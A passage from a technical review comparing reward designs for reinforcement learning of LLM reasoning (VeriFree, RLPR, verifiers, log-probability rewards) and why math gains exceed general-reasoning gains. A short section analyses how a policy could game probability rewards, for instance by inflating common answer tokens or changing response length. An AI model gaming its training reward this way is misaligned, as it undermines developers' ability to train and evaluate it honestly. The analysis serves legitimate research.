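Using the mean instead of the product clearly matters, since the policy trained with the product ended up worse than the untrained model. Each of the other two changes adds less than 3 points. With 747 questions in TheoremQA, the standard error of a difference is up to 2.6 points, so the benefit of these two changes is uncertain.

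Answer length may explain why the product of token probabilities works in VeriFree but fails in RLPR. VeriFree kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens, while RLPR has no such limit.

### Better rewards, nearly the same scores

Yu and colleagues compared the three kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-7B. The rule-based and RLPR policies trained on the same general questions, which excluded mathematics. The model-based row shows General-Reasoner, which Ma and colleagues trained with General-Verifier on their own selection of questions.

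| Reward during training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.3 | 32.4 |
| Rules | 55.1 | 36.2 |
| Model-based verifier | 55.4 | 37.4 |
| Probabilities (RLPR) | 56.0 | 37.6 |

RLPR beats training with a rule-based verifier by 0.9 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.4 on GPQA Diamond. Yu and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, so the first lead is nine questions, and the second is fewer than three. Both leads are smaller than the standard errors of the individual scores, which are about 1.6 and 3.4 points. A 0.9-point difference would be uncertain even on the full MMLU-Pro.

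The rewards themselves differed far more. In the AUC test described earlier, General-Verifier scored 0.69 on general questions, and the probability reward scored at least 20 percent higher, or about 0.83 or more. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to a best J of about 0.50, compared with 0.22 for rules. By the earlier estimate, training with rules should need about five times as many responses for an equally clear signal.

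One likely reason this advantage nearly disappeared is that the rule-based run also filtered out questions whose responses were all accepted or all rejected. If the rules reject every correct wording of an answer, the filter removes the question, so it doesn't harm training. The policy can still learn from the remaining questions, on which the rules rarely reward a wrong answer. Training may also have been long enough for both policies to learn most of what they could from the data.

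Results with other models fit this explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro accuracy rose from 46.4 to 49.3 percent with rule-based rewards and to 53.6 percent with RLPR, a lead of 4.3 points, or almost two standard errors. Yu and colleagues had to switch off the filter for the rule-based runs on Llama and Gemma because it would have removed more than 90 percent of the questions. On most questions, the rules gave every response the same reward, while probabilities could still be used to rank them. A probability reward may therefore help most when a policy rarely produces an answer that the rules accept.

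Rewards based on the policy's own probabilities helped less where rule-based rewards already worked. When Yu and colleagues combined the two on mathematics questions, scores rose by 4.0 points on TheoremQA but fell by 1.0 on Minerva, compared with rule-based rewards alone.

### Why the two papers rank the methods differently

In Yu and colleagues' tests, VeriFree scored 53.8 percent on MMLU-Pro, lower than both rule-based verification and General-Reasoner. But Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 general questions, once with VeriFree and once with the model-based General-Verifier, and report that VeriFree did as well or better.

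| Policy | MMLU-Pro: General-Verifier | MMLU-Pro: VeriFree | GPQA Diamond: General-Verifier | GPQA Diamond: VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.0 | 46.9 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 63.5 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.9 | 67.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

Both methods scored far higher than the untrained models, which got 33.3, 47.2 and 59.8 percent on MMLU-Pro. These tests used the whole exam, so VeriFree's lead of 1.3 points with the largest policy is about two standard errors. The other differences between the two methods on MMLU-Pro are negligible.

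The GPQA Diamond scores vary too much between tests to rank VeriFree and General-Verifier. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested the two 8-billion-parameter policies a second time with what they describe as the same settings. VeriFree scored 48.5 percent and General-Verifier 40.9 percent, a gap of 7.6 points compared with half a point in the first test. Averaged over four attempts per question, the scores were 45.5 and 44.1 percent.

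The two papers also compare different things. Zhou, Liu and colleagues changed the reward and kept the questions and base model the same. Yu and colleagues used VeriFree's official code to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model VeriFree's developers had not trained with the method, and compared it with policies that had different training setups. The 2.2-point gap they found between VeriFree and RLPR on MMLU-Pro is only about one standard error of the difference. RLPR's 7.8-point lead on TheoremQA is much harder to attribute to chance.

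The testing methods also differ. Zhou, Liu and colleagues had the policies pick the most likely token at each step, while Yu and colleagues mostly sampled tokens at random and capped responses at a shorter length. General-Reasoner scored 58.7 percent on MMLU-Pro in one paper and 55.4 percent in the other, a larger difference than any between the trained policies in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

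VeriFree may also be more sensitive to prompt wording. Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three prompts. RLPR did about equally well with all of them, while VeriFree lost 8 points with the prompt its developers had used. On the 7-billion-parameter model, however, that prompt worked better for VeriFree than RLPR's prompt did.

### Log-probabilities and credit for single tokens

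*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, by Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), compared these rewards under the same conditions and included the logarithm of the probability as another reward. The logarithm increases by the same amount when the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 as when it rises from 0.1 to 1, so it still distinguishes between responses when the reference answer is very unlikely. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH after training, both when it gave its most likely answer and when it sampled one.

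| Reward | Most likely answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Probability (as in VeriFree) | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 57.4 | 47.3 |
| Log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 |

All four rewards work about equally well when the policy gives its most likely answer. When answers are sampled, the policy trained with the log-probability reward loses more than 12 points. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that this reward heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, so the policy keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. The testing method can therefore change which reward looks best.

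In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) combined a log-probability reward with separate credit for each reasoning token. They show the model the reference answer and measure how likely each token of its earlier reasoning now seems, compared with its likelihood under the original model without the answer. Tokens that score higher than the rest get a larger advantage:

$$A_{t} = A + \lambda\,|A|\,\omega_t$$

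Here $A$ is the advantage of the whole response and $\omega_t$ is the token's relative score, between −1 and 1. Because $\lambda$ is less than 1, the adjustment can strengthen or weaken an update but not reverse it.

On MMLU-Pro, a small Qwen2.5 model scored 22.4 percent before training, 25.1 percent after training with right-or-wrong rewards, 26.3 percent with log-probabilities and 27.1 percent with the full method. These differences are small, but MMLU-Pro has enough questions to make the two-point difference between the full method and right-or-wrong rewards convincing. The GPQA Diamond results are less informative because the model's scores before and after training, 14.1 and 19.2 percent, were both below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The gain may come largely from better-formatted answers.

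### Correct answers in other words

When an answer has several correct wordings, VeriFree is no longer equivalent to a perfect verifier. Its expected reward then equals that of a verifier that accepts only the exact text of the reference answer, which is stricter than any rule-based verifier discussed so far. In one example from the first version of the VeriFree paper, the policy answered "Cepheid variables", while the reference answer was "cepheid variable stars".

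VeriFree still has an advantage over exact matching in such cases. Suppose sound reasoning always leads to a correct answer, but the policy words it as the answer key does only 5 percent of the time. In a group with four sound responses, exact matching would reward at least one of them only 19 percent of the time. VeriFree would always give each of the four a reward of 0.05, which is more than a response with a wrong conclusion would normally get.

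These rewards are only a twentieth of what a perfect verifier would give, and VeriFree doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the policy learns slowly from the question. RLPR uses GRPO, which would scale the differences in reward back up. Neither method can prevent wording from affecting the reward. If the answer key contains "sodium chloride", reasoning that spells out the name will tend to score higher than equally good reasoning that uses "NaCl".

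Zhou, Liu and colleagues added equivalent answers to the key for a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy improved slightly. The equivalents came from math-verify, so most were different forms of the same number or expression. Adding synonyms and paraphrases could have a larger effect.

### Long answers

The probability of an exact answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53, but a 100-token answer has a probability of about 0.00003, which is too small to train the policy.

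Kwiatkowski and colleagues confirmed this on mathematical proofs and on a set of general instructions with long answers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds the reference text more predictable. On the proofs, Llama-3.2-3B started at a perplexity of 3.62 and stayed there with VeriFree's reward. Using log-probabilities as the reward lowered it to 3.04, and using the mean token probability lowered it to 3.05.

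Plain supervised training on the reference answers, without any reasoning, also reached 3.04. The policies trained with log-probabilities and mean token probabilities had almost stopped reasoning, going from 474 tokens of it to about nine, including formatting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that in the untrained model, shorter reasoning tended to make the reference answer more likely, so the reward initially favored short reasoning. The reasoning later grew back on mathematics problems with short answers, but not on problems with long answers. Penalizing short reasoning kept the reasoning longer but lowered performance.

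Answers of moderate length seem to cause fewer problems. Zhou, Liu and colleagues used VeriFree to train Qwen3-4B on Ma and colleagues' questions, some of which have reference answers of seven tokens or more. The model scored 63.2 percent on MMLU-Pro and 45.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 63.5 and 42.4 percent after training on short answers only. Even the longer reference answers are far shorter than a proof or an essay.

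### What the policy already believes

A probability reward measures how strongly the reasoning leads the policy to the reference answer, whether or not the reasoning is valid. A policy that already remembers the answer may assign it a high probability even after a bad argument. RLPR's clipping and filter help because $r'$ is also high for an answer the policy knows, which leaves little reward to earn.

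The answer key offers some protection against the policy's factual errors, while a reference-free judge that makes the same errors does not. If a response states that protamine reverses warfarin, the policy assigns a lower probability to the reference answer, vitamin K, and the response gets a low reward. But if the policy assigns vitamin K almost no probability in any response, all the rewards are near zero and the policy learns almost nothing from VeriFree.

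VeriFree is also hard to exploit in the usual sense, because the policy can raise its reward only by becoming more likely to give the reference answer. RLPR's mean is easier to exploit, because the policy can gain undeserved reward by making common words in the answer more predictable. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between their reward and response length, but they measured this on responses from an existing model. A policy trained on the reward might still learn to raise it by changing the length of its responses.

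Zhou, Liu and colleagues report that the policy's average confidence in the reference answer rose along with its MMLU-Pro accuracy during training (correlation 0.82). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

### The answer key still has to be right

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, classes probability rewards as reference-dependent. These rewards automate the scoring but may still rely on answers that people wrote. The survey also warns that feedback that depends less on independent evidence is more vulnerable to miscalibration and correlated errors. The reference answer is the only independent evidence in a probability reward.

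Wrong answer keys could do more harm with a probability reward than with a verifier. With a yes-or-no verifier, a wrong key that no response matches has no effect, but a probability reward still ranks the responses by how likely they make that key. The effect is small in VeriFree when all the probabilities are tiny, and RLPR's filter should remove many of these questions. Neither safeguard works if the policy gives the wrong answer a fairly high probability.

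Zhou, Liu and colleagues dealt with this before training by having Qwen2.5-72B remove low-quality and noisy questions. A capable model still has to check each question once, but a model-based verifier would have had to judge each of the about 384,000 responses used in their 8-billion-parameter run.

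## How large is the gap between mathematics and general reasoning, and how much of it do verifiers explain?

In one comparison, training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 13 points on MATH-500, 9 on MMLU-Pro and 4 on GPQA Diamond. Verifier errors probably explain only a small part of the gap between mathematics and general reasoning, because the gap hardly changes when the model trains with more accurate rewards. What the model learned in pretraining seems to matter more. Answer formats and contaminated benchmarks also distort the comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

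### The gap on one model

The table below gives the accuracy, in percent, of the versions of Qwen2.5-7B that Yu and colleagues tested. Other researchers trained one of these, SimpleRL-Zoo, on mathematics with rule-based rewards. The general questions included no mathematics.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics, rules (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 76.3 | 54.1 | 36.2 |
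| General questions, rules | 76.5 | 55.1 | 36.2 |
| General questions, probabilities (RLPR) | 78.0 | 56.0 | 37.6 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned model | 75.4 | 54.5 | 34.2 |

Guessing accounts for a little of the gap. When a policy learns to solve questions it used to guess, its accuracy rises by less than the share of questions it learned to solve, because some of its guesses were already right. If guessing earns 11 percent on MMLU-Pro and 25 percent on GPQA Diamond, SimpleRL-Zoo's gains of 8.8 and 3.8 points correspond to solving an additional 9.9 and 5.1 percent of the questions. Both figures are still below its 13.3-point gain on MATH-500.

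Verifier accuracy seems to make little difference. In Yu and colleagues' AUC test, rules had a J of 0.90 on mathematics and 0.22 on general questions. Yet on all three exams, the policy trained with rules on general questions did at least as well as the one trained on mathematics. Replacing the rules with RLPR's better rewards raised all three scores by 0.9 to 1.5 points, so mathematics kept its lead.

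One weakness of this comparison is that verifier noise may have canceled an advantage of general questions, which should teach more about the subjects on MMLU-Pro and GPQA than mathematics does. The policies also ended up close to Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. Much of their gain may therefore consist of skills that ordinary instruction tuning also brings out, regardless of the verifier.

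The gap also depends on the model. The next table shows the gains, in points, for three models that Yu and colleagues trained on general questions with rule-based rewards.

| Model | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +13.5 | +9.8 | +3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | +4.1 | +3.7 | +6.5 |

Only Qwen improved much more in mathematics than on the other exams. Verifier noise can't easily explain this, since all three policies had rule-based rewards on the same kind of questions. One difference is that Qwen started as a base model, while Llama and Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to present an answer.

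### Test settings and answer format

The mathematics gain varies with the test settings. Yu and colleagues measured 76.3 percent on MATH-500 for SimpleRL-Zoo, but *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.0 percent for what appears to be the same policy. Their GPQA Diamond scores for it are almost identical. Starting scores vary even more. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B started at only 40.0 percent on MATH-500 and gained 31.4 points. That is more than twice SimpleRL-Zoo's gain in Yu and colleagues' test, but the final score was lower.

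On multiple-choice exams, a policy can also score higher without giving better answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) scored responses from three 7-billion-parameter base models, and from four SimpleRL policies trained from them on mathematics, in two ways. One used answer-extraction programs from public code, most of which look for a boxed letter first. The other used a single program that accepts an answer either in a box or in the text.

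On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 points with the uniform program. About 82 percent of the reported gain therefore came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. The base models tended to name the right option in a sentence, while the trained models put its letter in a box. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed nearly all their answers, and this effect almost disappeared.

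If format also inflated general-reasoning gains in other studies, the true gap is wider than their scores suggest, because removing its effect shrinks the general gain but not the mathematics gain. However, the 82 percent applies only to Lyu's prompts and programs. Format accounted for 56 percent of the gain with an extraction program that also reads letters in the text, and for only about 2 percent in a pair of models with 32 billion parameters.

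Teaching a model to follow instructions before reinforcement learning should remove most of this effect. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 16.0 to 59.7 percent before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, the model then predicted missing sentences in web texts and mathematical material, and a language model judge decided whether each prediction matched the original.

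This second stage added 5.1 points on MMLU-Pro, 8.1 on GPQA Diamond and 3.8 on MATH-500. A policy that has already learned to format its answers can therefore still improve on general exams with a model-based reward. The mathematics gain looks small partly because the policy already scored 83.6 percent. The second stage removed 23 percent of the remaining errors on MATH-500, compared with 13 percent on MMLU-Pro.

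### Does mathematics training carry over?

Mathematics problems have accurate verifiers, so training on them shows how reinforcement learning can affect general exam scores when the reward has little noise. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that mathematics training greatly improved GPQA scores. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems from the same collection but reports a smaller gain for one model and a loss for another.

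| Study and policy | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base | 60.4 → 87.8 | 42.6 → 57.7 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base | 75.5 → 87.4 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B | 80.9 → 82.9 | 38.1 → 35.9 |

The two Qwen policies started from the same model, but Huan and colleagues' policy gained 15.1 points on GPQA Diamond, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues' gained 4.9. The first policy also seems to have learned more mathematics, since it scored 55.7 percent on the AIME 2024 competition and the second scored 33.1 percent. Test settings may also explain some of the difference. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per question with slightly different settings, their Qwen policy's gain grew from 4.9 to 9.3 points and Gemma's loss shrank from 2.2 points to 0.4.

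Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain the mixed results by a change in how often the policy uses each strategy. Let $K$ be the set of strategies that mathematics training favors and $V$ the set that can solve a new question. In their simplified model, with a very weak penalty for drift, the chance that the trained policy picks a suitable strategy is

$$\frac{\pi_0(K \cap V)}{\pi_0(K)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original policy. Suppose a policy first approaches a chemistry question by calculating 30 percent of the time, by working through cases 50 percent and by recalling a fact 20 percent, and mathematics training favors the first two. If only calculation works, the chance of choosing it rises from 30 to 37.5 percent. If only recall works, the chance falls from 20 percent to zero. Mathematics training can thus help on one science question and hurt on another, even with a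 perfect verifier.

The researchers also compared 16 responses per question before and after training. The average number of strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But 12.7 percent of the trained policy's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 responses to the same question. The original model may have been able to produce some of these strategies, but too rarely for them to appear in the sample.

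Cheng, Hao and colleagues built Guru, a dataset covering six domains, and trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 questions from each domain in turn. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on questions from other domains. They improved at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program would do mainly after training on the same kind of task. The researchers suggest that pretraining had included far more mathematics, programming and science, so further training could more easily bring out what the models had already learned.

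Verifier noise doesn't explain this pattern well, because the same mathematics training, with the same verifier, improves some domains far more than others. Mathematics training can even beat broader training on a science exam, GPQA Diamond. In Cheng, Hao and colleagues' tests, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused policy with 32 billion parameters, scored 55.7 percent, while their own policy of the same size, trained on all six domains, scored 50.6 percent. Among policies with 7 billion parameters, the one trained on all six domains did better, scoring 40.8 percent to the mathematics-focused policy's 37.6 percent.

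### Calculation and recall

Subjects that rely on calculation make up a considerable share of MMLU-Pro. The exam has 1,299 physics questions but only 381 history questions, so an improvement in calculation raises the total score more than an equal improvement in historical knowledge. This could explain why mathematics training raises MMLU-Pro scores at all, and why it raises scores less on exams that test knowledge.

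Results on HEAD-QA, a set of medical exam questions, fit this explanation. Huan and colleagues' policy gained 2.6 points and Cheng, Huang and colleagues' Qwen policy gained 0.9. Shi and colleagues' two Qwen policies gained 1.0 and 2.4 points. The same four policies gained between 12 and 51 points on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces, so it should help little when the policy lacks a fact. But the test may also miss some improvement. Cheng, Huang and colleagues scored HEAD-QA by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, which normally leaves the policy no chance to reason in writing.

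Training on formal problems can raise scores in subjects that rely on recall as well as those that rely on calculation. *G1* (2025) describes policies trained on graph problems, which are puzzles about networks of connected points. On MMLU-Pro, this training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score in health from 37.65 to 53.0 percent and the 7-billion-parameter model's score in business from 53.91 to 62.76 percent. Graph problems contain no medical information, so the training must have improved how the policies used their existing knowledge or how they presented their answers. Their averages over all subjects stayed close to those of the original models, so their scores must have fallen in other subjects.

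*Composition-RL* (2026) also reports that adding physics questions to mathematics training improved results in law, which involves little calculation, as well as in engineering and chemistry. When the researchers combined physics and mathematics problems into single questions, the policy scored 4.1 points higher on MMLU-Pro than after mathematics training alone. Physics questions contain no legal facts, so missing knowledge can't have been the only thing holding the policy back in law.

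A clearer test would sort questions by how much recall and reasoning they require rather than by subject. A physics question may ask for a definition, while a law question may state a rule in full and require several steps of reasoning from it.

### Random rewards and contaminated benchmarks

Part of the mathematics gain does not require a working verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Lyu notes that rewarding the policy only for putting an answer in a box raised it by 13.8 points. The information in correct verdicts may therefore account for only about 8 of the 29 points on this model.

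Random rewards have a J of zero, so the average update should also be zero. Clipping may be why it is not. The usual clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, so clipping restrains only its decreases. Its probability therefore tends to rise, and the policy does more of what it already did most often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the policy spreads its probabilities.

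Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems could be reconstructed in a test for contamination. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Qwen2.5-Math's developers acknowledged that contamination was possible because the training and test problems in MATH are so similar.

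Memorized problems are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. When each string followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Training on the random strings without the instruction had a very different outcome. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training text contained no problems to memorize, so the instruction must have prompted useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

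Exams newer than the model offer a rough check on contamination. Qwen2.5-7B came out in September 2024, before AIME 2025. Shi and colleagues' version of the model gained 10 points on both AIME 2025 and AIME 2024, and it could have seen the 2024 questions in pretraining. This suggests that the gain did not require memorized answers, but 10 points is only three of the 30 questions.

Both effects can make mathematics look more responsive to verified rewards than it is. Scores on general exams can include similar gains, as the changes in answer format show. A fair comparison would require training the same policy with random rewards and subtracting the resulting gain on each exam from the gain with verified rewards.

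### What happens when the grading is exact?

Multiple-choice questions remove nearly all verifier noise from training, so training on them can show whether general subjects improve as much as mathematics when the rewards are correct. In *Warm Up Before You Train*, Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 100 questions from one subject at a time and tested it on other questions from that subject. The model gained 14.0 points in mathematics, 10.0 on MMLU-Pro's physics questions and 14.8 on its history questions.

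The gain on history questions does not show that the policy became better at reasoning, although taken alone it suggests that accurate grading closes the gap. The policy had learned to answer these questions with very short responses, which can work better than long arguments when a question depends on recall. Its score on MMLU-Pro as a whole fell by 8.5 points.

The researchers also warmed up the base model before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's reasoning about Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. The warm-up raised its physics score by 9.8 points, almost as much as reinforcement learning on physics questions had. Much of the physics gain can therefore come from general habits of reasoning, without any grading of physics answers.

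| Gain over the base model, in points | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | +14.0 | +10.0 |
| Warm-up alone | +10.2 | +9.8 |
| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning | +20.7 | +15.9 |

After the warm-up, reinforcement learning added 10.5 points in mathematics and 6.1 in physics, even though the grading was accurate in both subjects. The physics gain is close to the 6 points that Plesner and colleagues' policy gained on GPQA Diamond with exact rewards. The difference of about four points between mathematics and physics is uncertain because of the mathematics test's sampling error and the small number of training questions, but it suggests that accurate grading alone does not make general subjects improve as much as mathematics.

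Multiple-choice training is an imperfect control because the options also affect what the policy learns. In controlled experiments on MMLU-Pro, *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) found that training works better when the training and test questions have the same number of options and the wrong options are hard to dismiss. Weak results after multiple-choice training may therefore be due to the options rather than the subject.

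### Are general questions simply worse training data?

General datasets contain more unclear questions and wrong reference answers than mathematics datasets, and their questions can be too easy or too hard to learn from. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues prepared Guru, their final filter removed 89 percent of the science questions left after earlier cleaning and 54 percent of the mathematics problems. It dropped questions that a strong model never solved. It also dropped questions that a weaker model solved more often than the strong one, because this often meant the reference answer was wrong.

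The researchers set a stricter standard for science because they considered its data and its verifier noisier. They kept a science question only if the strong model's success rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than the weak model's. This rule also discarded many sound questions, so these percentages do not measure the share of bad questions.

A very small dataset can improve general reasoning more than a large supply of clean mathematics problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a single synthetic question that combined several disciplines. Over three runs, this training beat training on 8,000 MATH problems on most benchmarks outside mathematics. One question can teach very few facts, so the training must mostly have improved how the model uses knowledge it already had. For that kind of improvement, the choice of question seems to matter more than the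 size of the dataset.

Data quality and verifier noise are also hard to separate, because a vague reference answer both lowers the quality of a question and causes verifier errors. Filtering out questions that no model can answer removes some of both problems. When cleaning a dataset improves a policy, it is therefore unclear which problem had caused the harm.

### How much is left for the verifier?

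Training comparisons on general questions give a rough estimate of how much of the gap verifiers explain. With rule-based rewards on general data, Yu and colleagues' policy gained 9.7 points more on MATH-500 than on GPQA Diamond, and 3.7 points more than on MMLU-Pro. In the earlier comparisons, successful model-based verifiers and better rewards added 0 to 3.6 points over rules on GPQA Diamond and 0.3 to 4.1 on MMLU-Pro.

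By this estimate, verifier errors explain at most a little more than a third of the gap on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Pro, they could explain anything from less than a tenth of the gap to all of it. The upper figures are probably too high, because better rewards also raised mathematics scores and because the 4.1-point gain on MMLU-Pro came from both a better verifier and graded scores. But all of these verifiers still made errors, so a perfect one might have added more.

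Pretraining is better supported as the main cause, at least for Qwen models. This explanation is consistent with findings that Llama and Gemma show no similar gap, that transfer is easy between domains common in pretraining, and that random rewards produce large gains. Missing facts probably add to the gap on exams such as HEAD-QA and GPQA, but they can't explain why health scores rise after training on graph problems. None of these studies varied the content of pretraining, so the evidence for the pretraining explanation comes from comparing models that also differ in other ways.

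### An experiment that would separate the causes

The most direct test would compare the two subjects under the same pair of verifiers, one accurate and one noisy. Researchers would collect mathematics and general questions with short answers, matched so that the policy's initial accuracy is the same on both sets. People would list every acceptable wording of each answer so that a program could grade both sets almost perfectly. Researchers would then train separate copies of the policy on each set, one with this program and one with a verifier that makes the errors typical of general questions. The noisy verifier would have to grade a given answer the same way every time, as real verifiers do.

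If verifier noise causes the gap, training with the faulty verifier should improve mathematics much less, and training with the accurate one should improve general reasoning almost as much as mathematics. If the gap remains under accurate grading, the verifier is not its main cause.

A further run could include the necessary facts in each general question. If the gap closed only in that run, that would suggest missing knowledge had caused it. Repeating the experiment on models with different, publicly documented pretraining data would test the influence of pretraining. Sorting the test questions by how much calculation they require would show whether the exams favor calculation.

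All policies would first need the same instruction tuning, so that they knew how to format their answers. A run with random rewards would show how much they gain without any information from a verifier. The test should use new questions to avoid contamination, and far more of them than the 198 in GPQA Diamond. With 5,000 questions per subject and accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between two policies is about one point if their results are independent. Each setting would also need several runs to distinguish a difference of two or three points from the variation between runs.
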